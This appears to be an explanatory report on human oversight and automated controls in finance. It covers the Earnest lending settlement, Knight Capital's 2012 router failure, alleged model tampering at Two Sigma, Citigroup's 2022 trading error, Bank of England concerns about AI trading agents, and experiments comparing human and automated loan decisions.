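Much of the case against Earnest concerned disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a lender is liable for a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally, unless the lender can justify the practice. Regulation B had recognised this "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026).

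The federal position has since reversed. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to move away from disparate impact, and the CFPB stopped using it in supervision and enforcement, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule, effective 21 July, that removed the effects test. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

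Intentional discrimination is still illegal, including choosing a factor as a stand-in for race (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). But intent is harder to find in an automated decision than in a human one. Suppose an underwriter refuses people because of their race, and a developer unknowingly trains a model on those decisions. The model may keep refusing people of that race after the underwriter has left, even if nobody now at the lender intended it. The effects test could apply to that model without proof of intent.

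Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington in May. They argue in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026) that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and the courts. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and that the last brief is due on 12 January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, and thinks the CFPB may well win there because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

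The rule doesn't change state law or the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans but not student loans. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict anti-discrimination rules. A lender that operates nationally may therefore still need to test its models for unequal effects, even though federal regulators no longer look for them.

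The attorney general argued that Earnest's use of the Cohort Default Rate violated ECOA and therefore also state consumer protection law. That argument is now much weaker unless the courts reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. But she also alleged that the practice was itself unfair and deceptive under state law, and that claim doesn't depend on the federal rule. The claims about inaccurate reasons rest on a part of ECOA that the rule didn't change. Because Earnest settled, no court has ruled on any of these arguments.

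### What Earnest agreed to change

Earnest agreed to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and college rankings in its models, and to drop the green-card rule if it was still in use. It must also ensure that no underwriting model replicates that rule. This last requirement addresses the training problem, since a model trained on old decisions could keep rejecting the same group of applicants after the rule was removed.

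Earnest must list its underwriting models and knockout rules and test them every year for compliance with fair lending law. The current federal guidance on model risk, by contrast, excludes simple fixed rules. If underwriters still exercise judgment, Earnest must train them, control their overrides, check their decisions every year and keep records for four years. After an initial compliance review and report, it must send the attorney general annual reports for three more years.

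For each application, Earnest must also record the model's prediction, how it used that prediction, the outcome and, for loans it made, whether the borrower fell behind on payments. With those records, it could calculate how often people departed from the model and whether the loans they approved despite an unfavorable prediction were repaid. The agreement doesn't require that calculation, because its tests are for legal compliance rather than accuracy. It also doesn't require a person to review refusals. The attorney general treated underwriters' discretion, like the rules and the models, as a source of risk that needed its own controls.

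## Knight Capital and Two Sigma: trading without approval of each order

A firm whose computers make more than a thousand trades a second can't have a person review each order first, the way a lender can have an underwriter read each loan application. Its staff have to control trading by approving changes to software and models, setting limits and deciding when to shut a system down. In 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million from 45 minutes of mistaken trades that none of these controls stopped. At the investment firm Two Sigma, an employee allegedly altered trading models in secret for almost two years.

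### The server that a technician missed

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The fullest account of its error is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

One of Knight's main systems, a router called SMARS, took customers' "parent" orders and sent them to exchanges as smaller "child" orders. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders for 100 shares each. Such a program needs a running count of the shares it has bought so that it stops when the parent order is filled.

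Power Peg, an old function in SMARS, had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The move broke the function, so if anything activated it, it would keep sending child orders after the customer's order was complete.

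In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its developers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on, a yes-or-no setting on each order. Setting the flag to "yes" sent the order to the new function on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on any server with the old code.

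Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers, and no colleague reviewed the work because Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth began sending child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information did not reach SMARS.

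The old code processed 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 trades a second, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they should have.

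The 212 orders were correct, so having a person approve them would not have helped. The error arose afterwards, when the router turned each one into roughly 19,000 trades.

### What Knight's staff could see

From 8:01 that morning, orders for trading before the market opened caused an internal system to send e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight employees had received 97 of these e-mails by 9:30, when the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. To understand the error, an employee would also have had to recognise Power Peg as the name of a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier.

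After the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades Knight could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no control enforced it. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades happened. It gave no automatic warnings and did not display the limits, so staff monitoring it had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

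Knight therefore had people on the loop, but they were in a poor position to intervene. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate over the 45 minutes (2,700 seconds), the rate was

$6.65 billion / 2,700 ≈ $2.5 million per second

At that rate, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. Even if an alert manager had noticed the problem and disconnected the router within five minutes, Knight would still have had about $740 million of unwanted positions.

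Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, an understandable guess because the trouble had started just after Knight installed it. But this left the old code to handle new orders on those servers too, and more customer orders set off Power Peg. Disconnecting SMARS first would have stopped the trades even if no one knew the cause, but Knight had no procedure for when to do so.

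### Controls before an order leaves

The SEC already had a rule for this kind of risk. It adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block two sorts of order before it reaches the market:

- an order that would take a customer or the firm itself past a credit or capital limit set in advance
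- an order that looks like a mistake because of its price or size, or because it duplicates another

The rule doesn't require a person to approve any order. People set the limits, describe the controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive certifies annually that the controls comply.

A check against duplicates can be very simple. Before each child order leaves, the program tests whether

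shares already traded + shares in open orders + shares in the new order ≤ shares the customer ordered

If a customer wants 1,000 shares, 900 have traded and an order for 100 is open, the program blocks another order for 100 because it would bring the total to 1,100. The check works whatever caused the extra order. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it.

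Knight had controls at other points. One capped the price of an order at 9.5% away from the market price, but millions of orders at ordinary prices could pass it. It also did not cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the opening. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but Knight had not put anything similar on the router.

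Knight's compliance reviews missed the gap because they mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that those controls worked. Nobody considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, one trading desk had mistakenly used test data to quote prices to the market, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

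The chief executive's certificate of March 2012 was also flawed because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Regulators worry about clerks who approve individual cases without reading them, and an executive can approve a whole system in the same way.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight lost on the trades, so it can't have added much to the firm's reasons for wanting better controls.

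### Was the router a model?

Knight was a broker, so guidance for banks did not apply to it. A bank that traded with an identical router would have to decide whether to treat it as a model. Because the current American guidance does not count fixed rules as models, the decision would depend on whether the router used a statistical forecast to divide the orders.

The part that failed was a counter, which only does arithmetic, so a bank could lose $460 million through automated decisions that its model risk team had no duty to examine. In Britain, however, the bank would have to consider applying some model controls if the router's rules were complex and had a material effect on its business.

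Classifying the router as a model might not have prevented Knight's losses. A validator would have tested whether the new code divided orders sensibly, and on seven servers it did. The problem was that an eighth server was running a different program from the one everyone expected, which an examination of the design would not necessarily reveal. A software engineer with a checklist would have been more likely to find it than a statistician.

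This is a fair argument for keeping the definition of a model narrow, provided that another team is responsible for what falls outside it. The market access rule doesn't depend on that definition because it applies to orders, whatever kind of program sends them. Lending has no close equivalent. A bank that refuses applicants by a fixed rule has to give them accurate reasons, but no American rule requires the bank to run an automatic check on each refusal before it takes effect.

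### Two Sigma: models that changed after approval

Two Sigma manages clients' money using models that forecast how securities will perform, and these would meet any rulebook's definition of a model. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), an employee, Jian Wu, secretly manipulated at least fourteen models that he had created or helped to create, between November 2021 and August 2023. The SEC alleges that Wu told the firm these models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them effectively copy the forecasts of Two Sigma's other models.

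Federal prosecutors have also charged Wu. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports their allegation that Wu changed the models' parameters, or numerical settings, after the firm had approved the models and released them for use. They allege he did this to make the models look better than they were and increase his 2022 pay.

It may not be obvious why copying a good forecast would hurt anyone. Suppose a firm averages the forecasts of three models. Their errors are unrelated and have the same typical size, σ. Averaging lets the errors partly cancel out, so the typical error of the combined forecast is

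σ / √3 ≈ 0.58σ

Now someone changes the third model so that it copies the first. The first model's forecast then counts for two thirds of the average and the second's for one third:

σ × √((2/3)² + (1/3)²) ≈ 0.75σ

The typical error has grown by 29%, although each model on its own is as accurate as before. The firm also bets more heavily on whatever the first model favours than its managers intended. The SEC alleges a similar effect at Two Sigma, which bought and sold securities in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies. The SEC puts the harm to certain clients at $165 million or more, which Two Sigma repaid.

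This kind of error is hard to find with the usual tests. A validator who compares each model's forecasts with later outcomes will see good results, because the copied forecasts were good. Limits on order size may not help either, since a portfolio can build up the wrong positions through thousands of trades of normal size. The alleged changes at Two Sigma went on for 21 months, whereas anybody looking at the screen at Knight could tell within minutes that something was wrong.

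Both firms could have benefited from a simple check that the code and settings in use matched what the firm had approved. At Knight, a program that compared the code on the eight servers would have found the one that differed before the market opened. At a firm like Two Sigma, a nightly comparison of each model's settings with the approved ones would show any change by the next morning, as long as the person making the changes could not also edit the approved list. The firm could also block developers from changing live settings without a colleague's approval. This would slow urgent fixes, because a developer who found a fault at night would have to reach a colleague before fixing it.

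### Who answered for the errors

The SEC's order is against Knight alone. The technician made the kind of mistake people will always make, and Knight should have had a second person or a program to catch it.

Wu's case is different because it involves alleged deception. The SEC wants a court to bar Wu from the investment advice business, and wants him to give up the gains and pay a penalty. The criminal charges carry a maximum of 20 years in prison. Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) noted that prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive that September. ThinkAdvisor took the case as a hint that prosecutors were looking more closely at individuals who build trading models.

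The allegations against Wu did not clear Two Sigma, which had already settled with the SEC in January 2025 over a weakness in its models that the firm had known about for years. Even when an employee is to blame for deceiving the firm, the firm decides how easily one person can change a model that trades clients' money.

### Kill switches for one firm and for a market

A kill switch immediately disconnects a trading system from the market. A circuit breaker pauses trading in a security, or in a whole market, after a large price move. Either can work without human approval, which matters when an error grows by millions of dollars a second. An automatic switch set to stop SMARS when the unwanted positions reached $50 million would have acted after about 20 seconds.

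In the June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need guardrails that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Breeden thought that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic, and said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026) called this a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that those frameworks were enough.

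The speech raised the idea as a question and did not announce a plan. Breeden said that, for now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The worry is what happens if many agents start to trade and respond to the same events in the same way.

Controls like those Knight lacked would not stop many firms' agents from selling the same asset at once. Suppose fifty firms each have an automatic limit of $200 million on what their agents can sell in an hour. The agents all read the same bad news, and each firm's agents sell $150 million of the same bonds within the hour. Together they sell $7.5 billion, although no firm reaches its limit and every agent does what its owner wanted.

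This danger is behind the November 2026 warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system. According to Business Quarter, the committee also warned that agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond, even if each system worked as intended. It judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited, and wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

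Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The change may be smaller than it looks, because Hall had already named herding as a possible risk in 2025 and the committee's warning a year later was still mostly about what could happen.

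### Would AI agents follow the herd?

The evidence on herding is mixed. In the Federal Reserve study *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested language models on versions of classic experiments on whether investors follow one another. The models relied mainly on their private information and followed market trends less than people did. This suggests that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

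But the researchers could also make the models herd by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit. A trading firm would give its agents a similar goal, so the second result may be more relevant to real markets than the first. Laboratory conditions are still very different from a market in which thousands of agents affect the prices they respond to.

In June the Bank for International Settlements launched a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank that has language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). The planned work includes comparing the models with simpler rule-based agents, finding out what makes the models act alike and testing ways to change their behaviour. Breeden suggested that such work could also explore whether firms should build public policy goals into their agents' objectives.

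Buying AI from different suppliers may not keep agents from failing together. Members of the AI Consortium, the Bank of England's advisory group, noted that shared dependencies can cause related failures at several firms even when the models differ. For example, two agents built on different models might take prices from the same faulty data feed.

A market-wide switch triggered by price, the obvious choice, could stop agents from selling for good reasons. If a large company turns out to have hidden its debts, agents that all sell its shares are probably right, and stopping them would leave other investors holding shares at a price everyone knows is wrong. Hansen and Lee found that profitable herding can improve market discipline. A price trigger would also have been a weak defence against Knight's error, since the damage was spread over 154 stocks, many of which probably did not move far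 enough to set it off.

A narrower switch would halt only the malfunctioning agents, but someone would first have to identify them. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee said firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it acted for and what authority it had. Knight could not do this quickly even for its own trades, because the account that filled up on 1 August held positions from several sources and staff watching it could not tell which system they came from.

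## Citigroup's 2022 trading error: warnings that a person could dismiss

In 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered a basket worth $444 billion. Unlike the orders that Knight Capital's faulty router sent ten years earlier, which nobody approved, this order went through because the trader clicked three times to allow it. Automatic controls stopped most of it, but Citigroup's systems still sold $1.4 billion of shares in about fourteen minutes.

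The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give the fullest accounts of the error and explain why the two British regulators fined the bank's London trading firm. Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings.

### A number in the wrong box

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked to sell futures on a world share index. The trade would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so a trader planned to offset part of the risk by selling $58 million of continental European shares.

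The order system, called PTE, let traders set the size of a basket in dollars or in units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came to

58,000,000 × $7,684.40 ≈ $446 billion

(The regulators put it at $444 billion.) PTE divided this into orders for 349 stocks.

The trader then checked the basket's value in a field that normally multiplied the units by the previous day's closing price. The data feed for that price was down, and the program used −1 instead, so the field displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million, and a minus sign doesn't look odd on a sale. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value, but the trader didn't check them and clicked "Execute".

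A blank field would have been safer, because the trader would have had a reason to look elsewhere.

### 711 warnings and two buttons

PTE had two kinds of limit. A hard block cancelled an order, and the trader couldn't override it. A soft alert warned the trader, who could dismiss it and carry on. At 08:56 a single pop-up listed 711 warnings, 65 hard and 646 soft, and the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling.

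The pop-up offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader overrode the warnings without reading the whole list. The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion, and the remaining orders went to a final confirmation screen.

One of the soft alerts covered the total value of the basket, with a limit of $100 million. It should have been the most useful alert on the list, but it was at the bottom and, because of the missing market data, showed only that the value "cannot be found".

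The table follows the order through the controls. CitiSmart is the system that ran Citigroup's trading algorithms.

| Time | Control | What it displayed or did | Could someone dismiss it? | Who saw it, and what they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 08:56 | Value field in PTE | −58,000,000 | Information only | The trader clicked "Execute" |
| 08:56 | Hard limits on each stock | Cancelled 58 orders, $248 billion | No | The trader, in the pop-up |
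| 08:56 | Soft limits | 646 warnings | Yes, all at once | The trader overrode them |
| 08:56 | Final confirmation | 291 orders, about $196 billion | Yes | The trader clicked "OK" |
| 08:56 | Entry to CitiSmart | Rejected 7 orders, $7 billion | No | Needed no response |
| 08:56:40 to 08:56:46 | Alerts for large orders | 284 alerts | Information only | A monitoring desk did not escalate them |
| 08:56 to 09:10 | Automatic suspensions | Paused 242 orders, $163 billion | Only by monitoring staff | The same desk did not escalate them |
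| 09:07 | Risk system | An unexpected and growing short position | Information only | The trader found the error and cancelled at 09:10:30 |
| 09:31 | E-mail from a second monitoring team | Reported the problem | Information only | The first desk did not reply |

The pop-up appeared at 08:56 and orders were reaching CitiSmart by 08:56:40, so the trader took at most 40 seconds to get through the pop-up and the final confirmation. Reading 711 warnings at three seconds each would take about 36 minutes.

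### Fourteen minutes of selling

The case is mixed mode because a person chose and confirmed the basket, and an algorithm then decided when to sell and how much at a time. The trader had picked an algorithm that spreads a sale over the day in line with the usual volume of trading. By the time of the cancellation, it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. An algorithm designed to sell at once could have done far more damage before anyone noticed.

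An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The FCA says the fall coincided with Citigroup's sales, but does not say the sales caused it. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The trader found the mistake partly by luck. At 09:07 the trader opened the risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The system should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead it showed an $800 million position that would gain if they fell, and that position was growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the basket and needed several attempts to cancel it.

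Two teams should have noticed the error sooner. The desk that normally monitored the bank's own algorithmic orders was on leave and had handed over at 08:48, eight minutes before the error, to a desk that usually looked after clients' orders. As the market fell, the covering staff answered clients' questions, rang other trading desks and searched the news for the cause, while their own system showed 284 alerts pointing to a single trader at Citigroup.

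The second team's software, by contrast, filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, so staff saw only a small part of the order. They e-mailed the covering desk twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

Citigroup had already seen problems with its alerts in May 2018, when it lost $2.7 million on a client's trade. Staff had resubmitted a rejected purchase but missed the matching sale until the auction had closed. The monitoring system hadn't linked the two orders or ranked alerts by size, and Citigroup's own review recommended ranking them. For the 2022 basket, a single alert covering 284 large orders from one trader would have been much easier to act on than 284 separate alerts.

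### What the regulators faulted

The main criticism in both notices is that the London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order before it reached the algorithm.

In London, Citigroup had a hard block on orders for individual stocks, but only above $2 billion each. The intended basket contained about $166,000 of each stock on average, so an order could be about 12,000 times too large and still pass. Citigroup also had a hard block on orders for more than 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume. This would have stopped every order in the basket, but it applied only to orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms.

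A third limit paused trading in a stock once its price had moved a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. Staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed the new setting for more than two years. The PRA concluded that Citigroup would have sold significantly less with the limit at 5%.

The regulators also criticised the pop-up and the slow monitoring. The PRA criticised Citigroup's control testing too. The bank tested each system separately, so it had never checked what would happen in later systems if a trader wrongly overrode a soft alert. A tester could have checked this by entering an extremely large basket and clicking through every warning.

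### Who paid, and for what

The regulators applied their algorithmic trading rules to the typing error because PTE could send instructions that created orders in an algorithmic system. A bank might have argued that the error was not algorithmic trading, since the legal definition requires a computer to decide such things as an order's timing or size with "limited or no human intervention", and the mistake came before the algorithm started. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, this was the PRA's first enforcement action under those rules. The trader's three clicks did not take the case outside the rules, although a person's involvement can sometimes take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

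The two regulators calculated their fines separately:

| | FCA | PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue used as the base | £480.8 million | £242 million |
| Percentage for seriousness | 15% | 25% |
| Starting figure | £72.12 million | £60.5 million |
| Reduction for mitigating and other factors | 45% | 20% |
| Discount for settling | 30% | 30% |
| Fine | £27,766,200 | £33,880,000 |

The FCA calculated its fine from the revenue that desks using PTE had earned since May 2013. It chose that date because New York introduced its hard block then, so the fine reflected nine years without the control rather than one morning's mistake. The PRA used a single year's revenue but a higher percentage, partly because it had repeatedly told Citigroup between 2018 and 2022 that its controls were too weak. The bank had fixed many of the problems by then, but not all.

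The British fines totalled £61.6 million and, unlike Knight's penalty, exceeded the loss on the trades. Germany's regulator, BaFin (2024), fined a German Citigroup company another €12,975,000. Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024) reports that the company had outsourced its monitoring to London, but that BaFin still held it responsible.

### Was the trader the cause?

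Citigroup described the event as an individual error that it had identified and corrected within minutes, according to Banking Dive. That description has some merit, because the trader typed the number in the wrong box, checked one field when others were correct, and dismissed a list of warnings unread. The final confirmation is the hardest part to excuse. It was a short table that gave the total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" on a sale more than 3,000 times larger than intended.

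The PRA called the trader's mistake the "immediate cause", but held that the firm's controls should have stopped the basket. The strongest case for blaming the design concerns the pop-up warning. After an incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader who had closed the pop-up said that traders often saw it because of problems with market data and price limits. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the screen may have accustomed traders to dismissing the pop-up.

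To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a trader gets the pop-up 20 times a day, or 5,000 times a year, and two of those baskets contain a serious error. A trader who dismisses every pop-up is right 99.96% of the time and saves hours of scrolling. The habit is reasonable for the trader, but it makes the control worthless. The intended basket was well below PTE's dollar limits, so hundreds of size warnings should have been alarming on their own. But a trader used to closing the pop-up has no reason to notice how long the list is.

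Several checks by the same person also give less protection than they appear to. Suppose a desk enters 25,000 baskets a year, a trader uses the wrong box once in 2,000 baskets, and the final confirmation fails to catch one such error in 100. If the two failures are independent, a bad basket gets through once in

2,000 × 100 = 200,000 baskets

or once in eight years. But at Citigroup the trader had just seen a false figure that matched the intended one, and was probably confirming a decision that already seemed settled. If that raises the chance of missing the error at the last screen to one in two, a bad basket gets through once in 4,000, or about six times a year.

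The trader had a real chance to stop the order at the final confirmation and missed it, but hardly anyone would have read the pop-up properly. A firm that trades every day has to expect traders to make both mistakes sometimes, and managers at Citigroup had evidence that they were relying too much on traders. In 2020, internal auditors found that managers of a related business in the region were not monitoring when traders overrode soft alerts, including those in PTE. A count of overrides on the Delta One desk, where the error happened, might have shown that traders dismissed almost every alert.

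### Hard blocks and better questions

Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup imposed a $4 billion hard block on the London desk's baskets, cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million, and extended the trading-volume block to orders for its algorithms. It also returned the price limit to 5%.

These changes would stop another $444 billion basket, but not every costly mistake. If the trader had typed one zero too many and entered $580 million, the order would have been far below the new basket limit. The bank could lower the limit to $100 million, but then it would also block genuine large trades, and traders would press for exceptions. At another Citigroup desk, traders made about 985 changes to a size limit in fourteen months without the required approval. (Only 31 of them raised the limit.)

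Between $100 million and $4 billion, the bank still depends on someone taking a soft alert seriously. It could make that more likely by displaying the basket's total value first, in large type, and hiding the alerts for individual stocks until the trader asks for them. It would be better to have the trader retype the intended dollar value and have the program compare it with the basket's total. The program would then stop a trader who typed 58 million against a basket of $196 billion. This check takes a few seconds per basket and doesn't depend on the trader noticing anything. It would fail if the trader copied the total from the screen, so the program should ask for the intended value before displaying the total.

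Requiring a second person's approval is a more obvious remedy, but that person can also miss errors. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025) reported that two employees missed the error before a third caught it, 90 minutes after the entry. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said its automatic controls would have stopped the payment anyway.

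Reviews of other firms' controls since then have found mixed results. After the 2022 crash, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, began a review of pre-trade controls, including how firms use hard and soft blocks. Most firms had such controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten specialist trading firms it examined. At some of them, though, it was unclear who was responsible for those controls, which can allow a temporary limit to stay in place for two years.

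## Lending experiments: what human review adds and what it costs

Banks and regulators often rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. Experiments in lending have tested how well this works, with mixed results. In one, an automated system made more profitable car loans than human underwriters. In another, lenders had fewer late payments once they had more freedom to adjust a model's recommendations. The results depended largely on what information people had that the model lacked, and on what their employers rewarded.

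### Car loans: underwriters against a formula

The largest experiment took place at an American car lender whose borrowers paid about 19% interest on average. From 2013, the lender randomly assigned each application to a human underwriter or to an automated system that made the decision itself. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans, roughly half from each group. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares how those loans turned out.

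The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the money invested, and the automated system's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. The automated loans also had a default rate 1.6 points lower, even though their interest rates were 0.44 points higher. Some of the profit figures are estimates, because many borrowers were still repaying when the study ended. But the gap was 2.5 points among the roughly 18,900 loans whose full terms fell within the study, so the estimates don't explain the result.

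The automated system that won was fairly simple. According to Jansen and colleagues, the human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, and everyone in a tier got the same interest rate. The automated system put each borrower's details into a regression equation, much like a traditional credit score, so it could charge different rates to the safest and riskiest borrowers in a tier.

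The underwriters also had a reason to charge too little. The lender had to compete with other lenders for each loan. *Rise of the Machines* (Indarte, 2021), a set of comments on the study, reports that the lender paid underwriters an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. Offering a lower rate made an underwriter more likely to win the loan and earn the per-contract payment.

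The lender's underwriters needed an exception and had to charge more if a high-risk borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value, or $12,500 on a $10,000 car. Human underwriters made unusually many loans just below this limit. Jansen and colleagues found that automated loans in the same narrow band had a default rate 8 points lower after three years and a profit 7.5 points higher.

The automated system's advantage was also larger for riskier borrowers. It was 5.3 points for people with low credit scores and heavy debts relative to their income, and 2.6 points for people with high scores and light debts. *Rise of the Machines* reports that humans and the automated system performed similarly on low-risk, less complex loans. The researchers attribute part of the gap to people's limited ability to weigh many factors at once. Indarte asked whether complex loans might also be easier to manipulate,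 in which case the pay scheme would explain more of the gap. She suggested testing whether the humans beat the machine at maximising their own pay.

If better pay rules would have closed much of the gap, the experiment partly measured the effect of commissions. The result is still relevant because a bank that pays its reviewers for volume faces the same problem.

### Suppliers with a slider

Many suppliers act as lenders by letting customers pay for goods some weeks after delivery. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, a platform that scores such customers. Its neural network estimates how likely each customer is to pay on time and recommends a credit limit.

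In November 2018 the researchers gave a random half of 428 lenders an on-screen slider that could raise or lower the recommended limit. The platform told these lenders to use it when they had private information about a customer. The other half still saw only a fixed number.

Lenders with the slider made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, but did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, the share of their lending that slipped from current to late fell by 13% more than in the other group. The researchers call this default, but it includes payments only a few days late, so it is much milder than defaulting on a car loan. Their customers' credit scores from another agency, Experian, also improved by two or three points more on a 100-point scale.

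The improvement came almost entirely from customers that were private companies with no presence on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. The extra freedom made no measurable difference for private companies that had accounts. The researchers' explanation is that the model could already use public information about those firms, while the supplier's own dealings with a company were more valuable when little public information was available. One customer had told its supplier that it would eventually pay because "you were cool enough to give us 45 day terms".

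Human discretion made payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing to serve. But total orders also grew by 68% more for suppliers with the slider than for the other group. A supplier may sensibly accept some late payments to win a large customer, whereas the model was built only to predict payment. The order figures are totals for each supplier and include projections, so they don't show whether the late payers placed the extra orders.

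The study has some weaknesses. The platform didn't save the slider's movements, so the researchers had to infer its use from the amounts lent. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board. The group without the slider also used discretion. Before the experiment, the amount lent differed from the recommended limit by about 51% on average in both groups. The slider widened that difference by roughly 18 percentage points, so the experiment compares more human discretion with less, rather than human decisions with automated ones.

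### Why the two results can both be right

The car underwriters worked largely from the same facts as the equation, and the equation combined them better. But a supplier may know something that isn't in any database, such as that a customer pays late every January and always catches up by March.

The studies also differ in which cases people decided. A car underwriter had to decide every application, while a supplier on the platform, with more than 7,000 customers on average, could leave most recommendations unchanged.

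Choosing which files a person decides can matter more than the person's general skill. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right, and a person working alone would get 850 right. Replacing the model with the person loses 50 correct decisions. But suppose the person has special knowledge about 60 of the files, and would get 52 of them right where the model gets 40. If the person decides only those 60, the total rises from 900 to 912. Someone who is worse than the model overall can still improve the results if they can identify the files they judge better than the model does.

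Neither experiment tests the choice that banks usually face, which is whether to have someone review a model's decisions before they take effect. The car underwriters made the decisions themselves instead of reviewing the machine's. On the supplier platform, a person set the credit in both groups.

### Loan officers who have the final say

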